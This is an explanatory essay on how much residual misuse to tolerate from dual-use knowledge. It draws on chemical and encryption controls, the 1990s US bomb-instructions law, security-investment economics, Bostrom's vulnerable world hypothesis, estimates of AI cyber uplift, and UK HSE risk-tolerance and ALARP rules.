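# Residual risk from dangerous knowledge in chemistry, engineering, cybersecurity and frontier AI

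## The argument that no control stops all misuse

Dangerous knowledge is information or skill that has legitimate uses but can also help someone cause serious harm. States, companies and professions try to keep the benefits and limit the harm with licences, secrecy, export rules, customer checks and criminal law, but some harm still occurs. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all controls are in place. Chemical regulators, safety engineers and computer security specialists have had decades to work out how much of it to accept, while developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have had a few years.

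Ammonium nitrate is the textbook case of a product with both legitimate and harmful uses. Farmers use it as fertiliser, and both quarries and bombers use it in explosives. In software, a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks, which may reveal a security flaw that the software's maker can repair or an intruder can exploit. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who write on AI policy, note in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such tools have been better than humans at finding flaws for years, are free to anyone, and became core tools of defence. A student preparing for an exam and someone who hopes to start an epidemic may ask an AI model the same question about how a virus gets into a cell.

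Misuse means the deliberate use of knowledge, materials or an AI model to cause harm. An accidental fire in a farmer's fertiliser store is not misuse, and preventing one calls for different precautions. A safeguard on an AI model is any measure that makes it harder to misuse, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, or banning users.

The safeguards a developer can use depend heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor traffic, change the filters and cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it. Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that once capable models run on local hardware, the detection of misuse for weapons of mass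 destruction "has gone out the window", along with the enforcement of guardrails. This is right about detection by the provider but too strong about detection in general, since a person who wants a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, and a supplier may notice.

### The argument

Some version of the following turns up in almost every debate about dangerous knowledge:

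1. Nobody can withhold useful knowledge from every bad actor without withholding it from everyone.
2. Every known system of control leaks.
3. So a demand for zero misuse either amounts to a ban or goes unmet.
4. So the question is how much misuse to accept.

The opening premise depends on the fact that suppliers and developers can rarely see intent. A chemical supplier sees an order and a fuzzer's author sees a download, but neither sees what the person plans to do. The word "every" in the premise matters, though, because withholding a capability from many bad actors can block little legitimate use, while withholding it from the last few blocks much more. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, describes a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in which a restriction tends to block more legitimate use the closer it comes to the underlying capability. A language model that may not write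 about violence at all, for example, is useless to a crime novelist. The paper also describes a restriction that blocks hardly any legitimate use, in which a developer flags users who persistently produce harmful material and limits their access.

Governments can also withhold some things from nearly everyone. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a class of secret nuclear information called Restricted Data, as the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts. Few people need to know how to build a nuclear weapon, so that secrecy was tolerable, whereas withholding fertiliser would not be.

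The claim that every system leaks is a sound generalisation from experience, but it does not specify how much. It is true both of a control that lets through half of all attempts and of one that lets through one in a million. It also applies to bans, because a ban is itself a system of control. Taken strictly, the argument implies that the only knowledge safe from misuse is knowledge that nobody has produced.

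Finally, "accept" can mean either tolerating a risk while working to reduce it or giving it no further attention. The argument shows only that some misuse will occur. For some harms, the right target may still be as close to zero as possible.

### Three conclusions people draw

Many people who run safety systems conclude that society should keep the controls, estimate how much misuse gets past them, keep that amount low, and accept the rest for the sake of the benefits. Engineers decide where to stop with a rule called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires them to reduce a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Others conclude that governments and companies should drop restrictions because they fail anyway. Still others conclude that nobody should build a technology that can't be controlled.

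These policies are incompatible, and the argument alone supports none of them. All four steps are true of a school chemistry textbook. They would also be true of a simple recipe for a pathogen that could kill a large part of humanity, if one existed and had some use in vaccine research. Hardly anyone would want the same policy for both. The choice of policy therefore has to depend on how bad a single successful attack would be, how many people would attempt one, how much good the legitimate use does, and whether someone could still stop an attack at a later stage.

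Managing residual risk makes sense if the benefits outweigh the harm that controls fail to prevent, and if somebody can estimate that harm well enough to notice when it grows. Fertiliser meets both conditions reasonably well. A single leak of the hypothetical pathogen recipe, however, could cause all the harm the controls were meant to prevent, leaving little to manage.

Abandoning a restriction because it is imperfect is justified only if it does no good, or if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. People often skip this step and go straight from "criminals will get it anyway" to "drop the rule". The economist Harold Demsetz described the mistake in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He criticized the habit, in the economics of public policy, of comparing an existing imperfect arrangement with an ideal one, which he called the "nirvana approach". He wanted analysts to choose instead "between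 alternative real institutional arrangements". In the same passage, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), he adds that the habit invites three fallacies: that the grass is always greener, that there is a free lunch, and that people could be different.

Someone who wants to scrap a rule because determined criminals evade it is comparing the rule with a perfect one. The useful comparison is between the rule as it would work in practice and having no rule, taking into account the many less determined people who would give up at the first obstacle. Demsetz's criticism also applies to the demand for zero misuse, because every real arrangement fails when compared with an ideal in which people are, more or less, different.

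The mistake is easy to make. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, says that Demsetz made it himself two years before he criticised it, in a paper on property rights that purported to compare institutions but analysed only one. Exposing the mistake does not prove that any particular restriction is worthwhile, and some respectable arguments against restriction do compare real alternatives. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that capable open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so keeping dangerous AI capabilities scarce would take ever more intrusive measures to gain a little time. They grant that restricting access may help in the short run, but they would rather put the effort into resilience, society's ability to block, withstand and recover from harm. Anyone who disagrees with them has to dispute the size of the burdens and benefits, which is much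 more useful than arguing over whether a control stops all misuse.

The policy of not building a technology assumes that its worst misuse would be so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs all the good the technology would do. Anderljung and Hazell write that it may become wise to refrain from developing certain AI systems that have both good and bad uses if the problem of dangerous capabilities that emerge unplanned "becomes sufficiently severe". The policy also assumes that one developer's restraint would prevent the technology from being built, or at least delay it usefully. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt this for AI because its core techniques are well known and rivals can match a leading model within months, whereas nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. If they are right, one company's restraint would delay the technology by only months, and a lasting halt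 would need an agreement among all capable developers, which would be imperfect like other controls. This is a serious difficulty for the policy but does not refute it, because for a grave enough harm an imperfect agreement might still be better than none.

### The bomb-instructions bill

The argument that no control stops all misuse is usually about materials or equipment. In the 1990s the US government twice tried to restrict information itself, and both attempts faced this argument directly.

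In April 1995 a bomb destroyed much of the federal building in Oklahoma City. Within hours someone had posted a recipe for a similar device online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein of California tried to criminalize distributing such instructions. Her first draft would have punished anyone who had reason to know that the information could help someone make a bomb. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union objected that this would have made newspapers liable for describing the Oklahoma City bomb, according to the Reporters Committee's *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995). The Senate passed a narrower version that June, which covered only people who intended or knew that the information would be used in a crime.

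Frank Tuerkheimer, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, told senators that a ban on Internet postings would be futile because terrorists would avoid a medium that might expose them and go to a library instead. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution*, he held up a Department of Agriculture manual to make the point. Senator Orrin Hatch raised the problem of legitimate users, since many people in the explosives industry teach others to make explosives as part of their job.

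Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure from the 1996 antiterrorism act and asked the Justice Department for a study. They also removed it from defence bills in 1996 and again in 1997, by which time the study had appeared. The department found that anyone could easily get detailed instructions from ordinary reference books, the underground press and the Internet, and that circumstantial evidence linked such material to a number of crimes. It drew a different lesson from this easy availability than Tuerkheimer had. It concluded that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of speech, would be an obstacle to an indiscriminate ban, but that Congress could punish people who passed on instructions in order to further a crime, and that existing statutes did not fully cover them.

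Feinstein and Hatch revived the measure in May 1999, a month after the school massacre in Littleton, Colorado, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bill Takes Aim at Bomb Instructions on Net*. Congress enacted a version that year. The law makes it a crime to teach or distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction intending them to further a federal crime of violence, or to give them to someone knowing that person plans such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The offence remains in the US Code, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842* shows.

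Congress gave up on controlling the information and settled for punishing a kind of complicity, so the recipes stayed available. Publishing a recipe on a website for the world at large, with no criminal purpose and no particular criminal in mind, is not an offence under the 1999 law. This left out most of Feinstein's examples. The cases she read to the Senate in June 1997, in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), were largely of boys of 14 or 15 who had found instructions online. She also cited federal figures of 15 juveniles killed and 366 injured while making explosive devices between 1992 and 1995. She blamed most of this on the Internet, which is hard to credit for years when few homes had a connection. But Tuerkheimer's point about terrorists and libraries has much less force for a bored teenager, who might well not have gone to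 a library for instructions.

### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much guessing as a 40-bit key. US law classed encryption as a munition because its main users had been armies and spies. In the early 1990s the State Department generally let companies export commercial products with keys of up to 40 bits and refused most stronger ones, with exceptions for uses such as banking, because officials wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States.

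In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department for permission to export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the same source code. The department allowed the export of the book but classed the disk as a controlled defence article. New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015) describes this case and that of Phil Zimmermann, whom the Justice Department investigated for three years because foreigners had obtained his free encryption program, PGP, from American websites. Software companies that could not get export licences made a second, weaker version of their products for customers abroad.

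Officials also tried to let everyone have strong encryption without losing access themselves. The Clipper Chip, which the White House announced in 1993, would have strongly encrypted telephone calls, but two federal agencies would each have held part of a spare key to every chip. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. The administration eventually abandoned the scheme.

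The government relaxed the export rules more gradually, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's regime to the Commerce Department's. In 1998 the administration allowed exports of 56-bit products to most destinations after a one-time review. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell products of any key length to private customers everywhere except in seven countries that it listed as sponsors of terrorism. Review and reporting requirements remained.

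Kapoor and Narayanan credit the rollback to court rulings and executive action, but the courts contributed less than that suggests. In May 1999, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, won a 2–1 ruling from a federal appeals court that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew the opinion in September to rehear the case, but never did. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but did not decide whether the rules were lawful. Bernstein's suit ended in 2003 with a judgment that he had no standing to sue (Brausch, 2016), after the government had promised not to enforce parts of the rules (McCullagh, 2003). Pressure from industry and Congress probably mattered more. A House bill to loosen the controls had 258 co-sponsors.

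The controls did not fully stop encryption from spreading, and *A Milestone in Encryption Control* judges that even in the early 1990s they were becoming less able to do so. But New America, whose paper argues for strong encryption throughout, says that they let the government delay its spread abroad, and delay was a large part of what officials wanted. The controls also left ordinary users with weaker products, which did more harm as banking and shopping moved online. By 1999 the harm clearly outweighed the benefit. The spread of some encryption despite the controls would not by itself have made them pointless. The judgment against them also depends on two features of the case that do not hold for all dangerous knowledge. Officials feared a gradual loss of intelligence rather than a single disaster, and the source code was already in a book that anyone could mail abroad.

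## How to calculate the misuse that remains

A short calculation can estimate how much harm gets past a control that leaks.

Let N be the number of attempts in a year and p the chance that each one succeeds. The expected number of successes a year, written λ (lambda), is N × p. The expected harm a year is λ multiplied by the harm per success. "Expected" means averaged over many imagined repetitions of the year, so 0.01 expected successes a year is about one success a century.

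The same λ gives the chance of at least one success over a longer period. If attempts succeed or fail independently and λ stays constant, the chance that nobody succeeds in t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. When λt is large, the chance is already near 1, so increasing λ further barely changes it.

### An invented example

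All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so λ, the expected number of successful attacks a year, is 0.01. A developer then releases an AI model. Without safeguards, the model would make each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, which would raise λ to 0.1. This increase in a person's chance of causing harm is the model's uplift.

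If safeguards block the model's help in 90% of attempts, the 900 unaided attempts keep their old chance of success and contribute 0.009 to λ. The 100 that get help contribute 0.01, for a total of 0.019. If the safeguards block help in 99% of attempts, the total is 0.0099 + 0.001 = 0.0109.

| | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in ten years | Added deaths a year if a success kills 100 | Added deaths a year if a success kills 10 million |
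| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI model | 0.01 | 9.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Model without safeguards | 0.1 | 63.2% | 9 | 900,000 |
| Safeguards deny help to 90% | 0.019 | 17.3% | 0.9 | 90,000 |
| Safeguards deny help to 99% | 0.0109 | 10.3% | 0.09 | 9,000 |

The last two columns give the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds to what is already possible. If a success kills 100 people, the 90% safeguard leaves 0.9 added deaths a year. Many people would tolerate that for a widely useful model, which might well save more lives than that through medical research. If a success kills 10 million, the same safeguard leaves 90,000 added deaths a year, and even the 99% safeguard leaves 9,000.

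Added deaths in the 10 million case would fall back to 0.9 only if the safeguards failed in no more than one attempt in a million. At 1,000 attempts a year, that is an average of one failure every thousand years. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is that low, a developer would need about three million realistic test attempts with no failures.

The example also leaves out several factors that would increase the remaining misuse. A model that makes an attack easier may tempt more people to try, so N could rise along with p. Each attempt is also a whole plot that can involve many requests, while a safeguard usually acts on one request at a time. If a filter has an independent 90% chance of stopping each request, someone who tries ten phrasings has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

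### Why the cheapest total is rarely at zero harm

Replacing the 90% safeguard with the 99% one averts 0.81 expected deaths a year in the 100-death case. If society would pay $10 million to prevent one death (another invented figure), the improvement is worth up to $8.1 million a year, including the value of any legitimate uses lost. Improving the safeguard again to 99.9% averts only another 0.081 deaths a year, worth $810,000. Each further step averts a tenth as much as the one before, and there is no reason to expect it to be cheaper. Eventually the next step costs more than the harm it would prevent, even though some harm remains. In the 10-million-death case, the first step is worth $810 billion a year, so that point comes when much less misuse remains.

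Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, applied this kind of reasoning to law enforcement. He asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". In his model, the damage from crime is the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders, and each additional offence does more net damage than the last. Catching and convicting offenders also costs money, and the cost rises with the share convicted. The best policy minimises the total loss to society from crime, enforcement and punishment. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, describes the result as an optimal amount of crime.

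Becker's model assumes that people commit a crime when it offers them more than other uses of their time, so a higher chance of conviction deters some of them. But someone who expects to die in an attack may not care about conviction. This assumption about motives matters more here than Becker's choice to count an offender's gain as a benefit to society. Counting that gain seems perverse for a mass poisoning, but leaving it out only lowers the optimal number of offences.

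Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds with no extra security, and L the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The expected loss with no extra spending is then vL. If the firm spends z, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v), and the firm wants to maximise

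net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) frames the same problem as minimising the sum of spending and remaining expected loss. Either way, the firm should stop spending when one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a firm has an expected loss of $1 million a year from breaches, and spending z dollars on security divides its chance of a breach by 1 + z/250,000. (These numbers are invented, but the formula belongs to one of the two families that Gordon and Loeb studied.) The firm's total cost, meaning its spending plus its expected loss, is lowest when it spends $250,000, which leaves half the original expected loss and brings the total to $750,000. Spending $750,000 would cut the expected loss to $250,000, but the total would be $1 million, the same as if the firm had spent nothing.

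For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and they found that it is usually well below that. They also found that extremely vulnerable data may not be worth protecting, because securing it can be so expensive.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that more spending always reduces the chance of a breach, that each extra dollar reduces it by less, and that no amount reduces it to zero. They also assumed that the firm faces a single threat, that it cares only about the average outcome, and that its spending does not affect the threat level. These conditions allow many functions besides the two families, and Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was the limit for all of them.

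Gordon and Loeb's limit on optimal spending does not hold for every function that meets their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed one for which optimal spending comes arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. By dropping a technical smoothness requirement, he got arbitrarily close to 100%. He credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which departed further from the original conditions.

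*SECAdvisor* (2023) describes a stronger condition under which the 37% rule does hold. S must be log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes at most the same *proportion* of the remaining vulnerability as the dollar before it. Let u be the fraction of the original vulnerability that remains at the best level of spending. Log-convexity and the rule that the last dollar prevents one dollar of loss together imply that spending is at most u × ln(1/u) of the expected loss. That expression is largest when u = 1/e, where it also equals 1/e, or about 37%. So a firm that spends the full 37% still has 37% of its original vulnerability.

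Willemson's functions break this condition because they describe protection that becomes perfect, or nearly perfect, at a finite cost. As spending approaches that amount, each extra dollar therefore removes a growing proportion of the remaining risk. Some real measures work like this, such as destroying the only copy of a file. *Investing in Cybersecurity* therefore treats the 37% rule as widely valid, but not when its assumptions fail.

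The assumption of a fixed threat level is a bigger problem for misuse, because attackers look for weak targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. The defender's best spending can then jump between nothing and "all in", and can be as high as the whole potential loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) also accounts for attacks clustering in time. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone should spend on preventing misuse. Even with these corrections, the lowest total cost usually still leaves some harm.

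Gordon and Loeb also exclude losses above some very large amount, so their model does not cover national assets or cases "where a loss could be catastrophic". They consider it unrealistic to assume that anyone facing such a loss would care only about the average loss.

### The case against averaging

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that some misuse must be almost completely prevented. Bostrom, a philosopher, imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy and bans on materials would soon fail, and people would start destroying cities. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as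 anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Part of the argument depends on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and could not be deterred. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city once a year, and each attempt had a 1% chance of success, λ would be 80.

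At that level, even halving the number of attempts achieves little, because λ is still 40 and a year without a destroyed city is still practically impossible. Bostrom also considers halving the residual before anyone knows how dangerous a new technology will be. He guesses that this would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is uncertain over several orders of magnitude. Halving covers about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six.

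Deterrence fails against people who accept their own destruction, even if the police are certain to catch them. Restricting materials doesn't work if the ingredients are already widely available. Bostrom concludes that a *general* ability to survive such technologies would need extremely effective preventive policing, based on surveillance of everyone, and strong global governance. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

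A separate argument concerns ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. In an average, good years can offset a very bad one, but no good years follow ruin. If a gamble doubles a person's wealth 99% of the time and takes everything the other 1%, the average outcome nearly doubles with every round, yet someone who plays 500 rounds has less than a 1% chance of having anything left. In the same way, 1 − e^(−λt) approaches certainty as t grows, for any fixed λ above zero. A civilisation that accepts a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of ruin has only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

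Averages can also mislead when there is no clear upper limit to the harm. Suppose the chance that an attack kills more than x people is proportional to 1/x, up to the world's population. Attacks that kill between 10 and 100 people then contribute as much to the expected death toll as the far rarer ones that kill between 10 million and 100 million. Attacks with fewer than 1,000 victims account for less than a third of the total, so an average estimated from a record of only small attacks would leave out most of the expected deaths. If the harm had no limit, the average would be infinite.

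### Replies

If a loss counts as infinite, every option with any chance of causing it has an infinite expected loss. Releasing an AI model, banning it and monitoring the whole population each carry some chance of disaster, so expected loss can't be used to rank them. It is more useful to look for the option with the lowest chance of ruin, but the ruin argument then still depends on estimates of probability.

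The conclusion that ruin is certain in the long run also depends on λ staying constant. If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total chance of ruin over all future time is about 13%. Bostrom says periods of vulnerability can end when protective technology arrives. He also favours delaying dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and measures such as providing DNA synthesis through a few closely monitored companies. These would reduce the risk, though they would not provide the general protection he describes.

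That general protection would have serious drawbacks, most of them not financial. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the flagged recordings. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output, and savings from reduced ordinary crime might cover that.

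He then lists the system's dangers. It could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom also thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Permanent tyranny is also a kind of ruin, so the system would lower one unrecoverable risk while raising another. Bostrom doesn't decide whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and his argument does not establish that the world should build the system.

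The hardest problem is estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Eighty years without a success would show, with 95% confidence, only that λ is below about 0.037. Such a record would be consistent with every row of the invented table except the model without safeguards, and also with a λ of one in a billion. If a success would kill 10 million people, expected deaths could be anywhere from almost none to 370,000 a year. The absence of past successes therefore can't show that a catastrophic risk is tolerable, nor does it support Bostrom's figure of one person in a million.

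For the gravest harms, though, averaging and the ruin argument lead to more similar conclusions than their advocates suggest. In the invented example, under simple averaging, safeguards already had to fail no more than once in a million attempts. The advocates still disagree about how much freedom and legitimate use to give up for the last reductions in risk, and the answer depends on probabilities nobody has been able to measure.

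### Using uncertain numbers

For less extreme harms, there is at least some evidence. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI models add to the damage from cyberattacks. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they calculated expected annual damage as number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

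They broke down the chance of success further with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, each estimated assuming the previous step worked.

The team first estimated each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They then asked how it would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-competition problems) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They compared the baseline with a model that matched the best benchmark results as of October 2025 and with one that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

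No data connect a benchmark score to the number of successful ransomware attacks, so the team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates. Nine agreed to work on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each quantity and capability level, the specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their reasoning in a workshop and then estimated again. One scenario required about 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts, and had one human specialist check the results for implausible values.

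The full ranges matter because the most likely value can be far below the average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the lowest possible value is 1, the most likely 2 and the highest 30, the mean is 6.5, more than three times the most likely value. The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of total damage. Each draw uses the same expert's ranges for every quantity, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces consistently high totals.

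In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI models of October 2025 than without them. It rose most for amateur phishing. No single quantity drove the increases across all scenarios, which suggests that safeguards aimed at only one quantity, such as the number of attackers, would fail to address much of the increase.

Murray and colleagues give most of the good reasons to distrust the count of seven. Expected damage fell with AI in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools would hinder the attackers, but their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which alone lowers an average. In the example above, cutting the highest value from 30 to 3 lowers the mean from 6.5 to 2 without changing the most likely value. Some of the measured effect of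 AI may therefore come from how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

In the ransomware scenario for small businesses, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. The humans estimated a much larger increase in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. They also disagreed widely with each other, most of all about what the hardest benchmark tasks would mean for real attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding where two people disagree, because each person has to give a figure for every step.

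The calculation also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI model's abilities, which corresponds to the row without safeguards in the invented example. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could usually get past them. They propose including the probability that an attacker gains access as a further factor. They also left out improvements in defence. Their method can't easily handle an attack that nobody attempts today, because any multiple of zero attempts is zero.

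Rare disasters are the most serious gap. The experts estimated average damage, but Murray and colleagues doubt that people can intuitively account for extreme cases when estimating an average. They suggest modelling those cases separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. Safety engineers also express frequency limits for large accidents this way.

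## How safety engineering decides what risk to tolerate

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, on the English coast. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear power. Until then, experts had mostly discussed such questions among themselves. The HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. The HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to all workplace hazards.

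HSE calls a risk acceptable only if people are prepared to take it more or less as it is. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible.

### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It rules out an *unacceptable* risk whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce it or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. A *broadly acceptable* risk is so low that HSE would not usually ask for further precautions, although the law still requires any that are reasonably practicable.

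Risks in between are *tolerable* only if the operator meets certain conditions. The operator must assess the risk on the best available evidence, use the result to choose controls, and keep the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must also review the risk periodically, in case new knowledge or technology makes a further reduction possible.

HSE puts the limit for an individual's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable for both groups. Someone exposed at the public limit for 50 years would have about a 0.5% chance of dying from that hazard.

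HSE got these numbers by looking at risks people already ran. About 1 in 1,000 was the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. HSE reasoned that the public's limit should be at least ten times lower, and noted that the resulting 1 in 10,000 also matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which does not worry people enough to change how they behave.

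This is a fairly weak foundation. Miners who tolerated a risk of 1 in 1,000 may have had little choice of work, and their tolerating it does not show that anyone ought to impose such a risk. The factor of ten is just a round number. What industry can achieve also influenced the figures. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a public limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could broadly meet it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general.

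In practice, the limits rarely determine whether a risk is tolerated. In 1999–2000 the annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 for British construction workers and 1 in 13,000 for workers in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing other than sea fishing, both far below the limit for workers. HSE says the public's reaction to a hazard often matters more. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though deaths had been rare.

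The individual limits address one serious objection to adding up costs and benefits, which is that the people who bear a risk may not be the ones who benefit. A dam endangers the people just below it and supplies water or power to people far away. Total benefits can far exceed total costs even when a few households bear nearly all the danger. The limit caps the risk that anyone can impose on those households, but it doesn't give them a share of the benefits, and even within the limit they may still bear far more risk than anyone else. HSE leaves the fairness of that to public debate, elected bodies and the courts.

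HSE also rejects pure cost-benefit analysis because that method sets no upper bound on risk. It considers some risks unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences would be too extreme. This resembles Bostrom's concern about the devastation of civilisation, but HSE's numerical limits do not include one for devastation on that scale.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether securing the roof and sides had been "reasonably practicable", which Lord Justice Asquith held is narrower than "physically possible". The employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may omit the precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

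To reject a precaution, the employer therefore has to show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, not just somewhat higher. HSE infers that the disproportion must be larger to count as gross when the risk is greater, but it has published no formula. HSE doesn't consider whether a particular company can afford the measure, since otherwise a struggling company could run a more dangerous plant than a rich one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same rule to nuclear sites.

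Most decisions don't involve a calculation. Inspectors usually compare a workplace with established good practice, assuming that whoever set the standard has already weighed the risk against the cost. Calculations matter for large or unusual investments, where there may be no standard to follow.

### A decision with numbers

Suppose a gas leak at a chemical plant would kill ten workers, and engineers estimate its chance at 1 in 2,000 a year, close to the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. A remote shut-off valve would cost £800,000 over the plant's remaining 25 years and cut that chance to 1 in 10,000 a year.

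The valve would prevent 10 × (1/2,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.004 expected deaths a year, or 0.1 over 25 years. To compare this with the cost, the operator needs a value for preventing one death. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical sites, used about £1.65 million at 2008 prices. This value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. A value of £1 million, for example, means the average person would pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying.

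At £1.65 million per death, the valve's benefit is worth £165,000. The valve costs 4.8 times that, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. But the withdrawn guidance described a disproportion factor that rises from 1 for the lowest tolerable risks to a suggested 10 near the upper limit. The plant is near that limit, and with a factor of 10 the operator must spend up to £1.65 million for this benefit, so it should install the valve.

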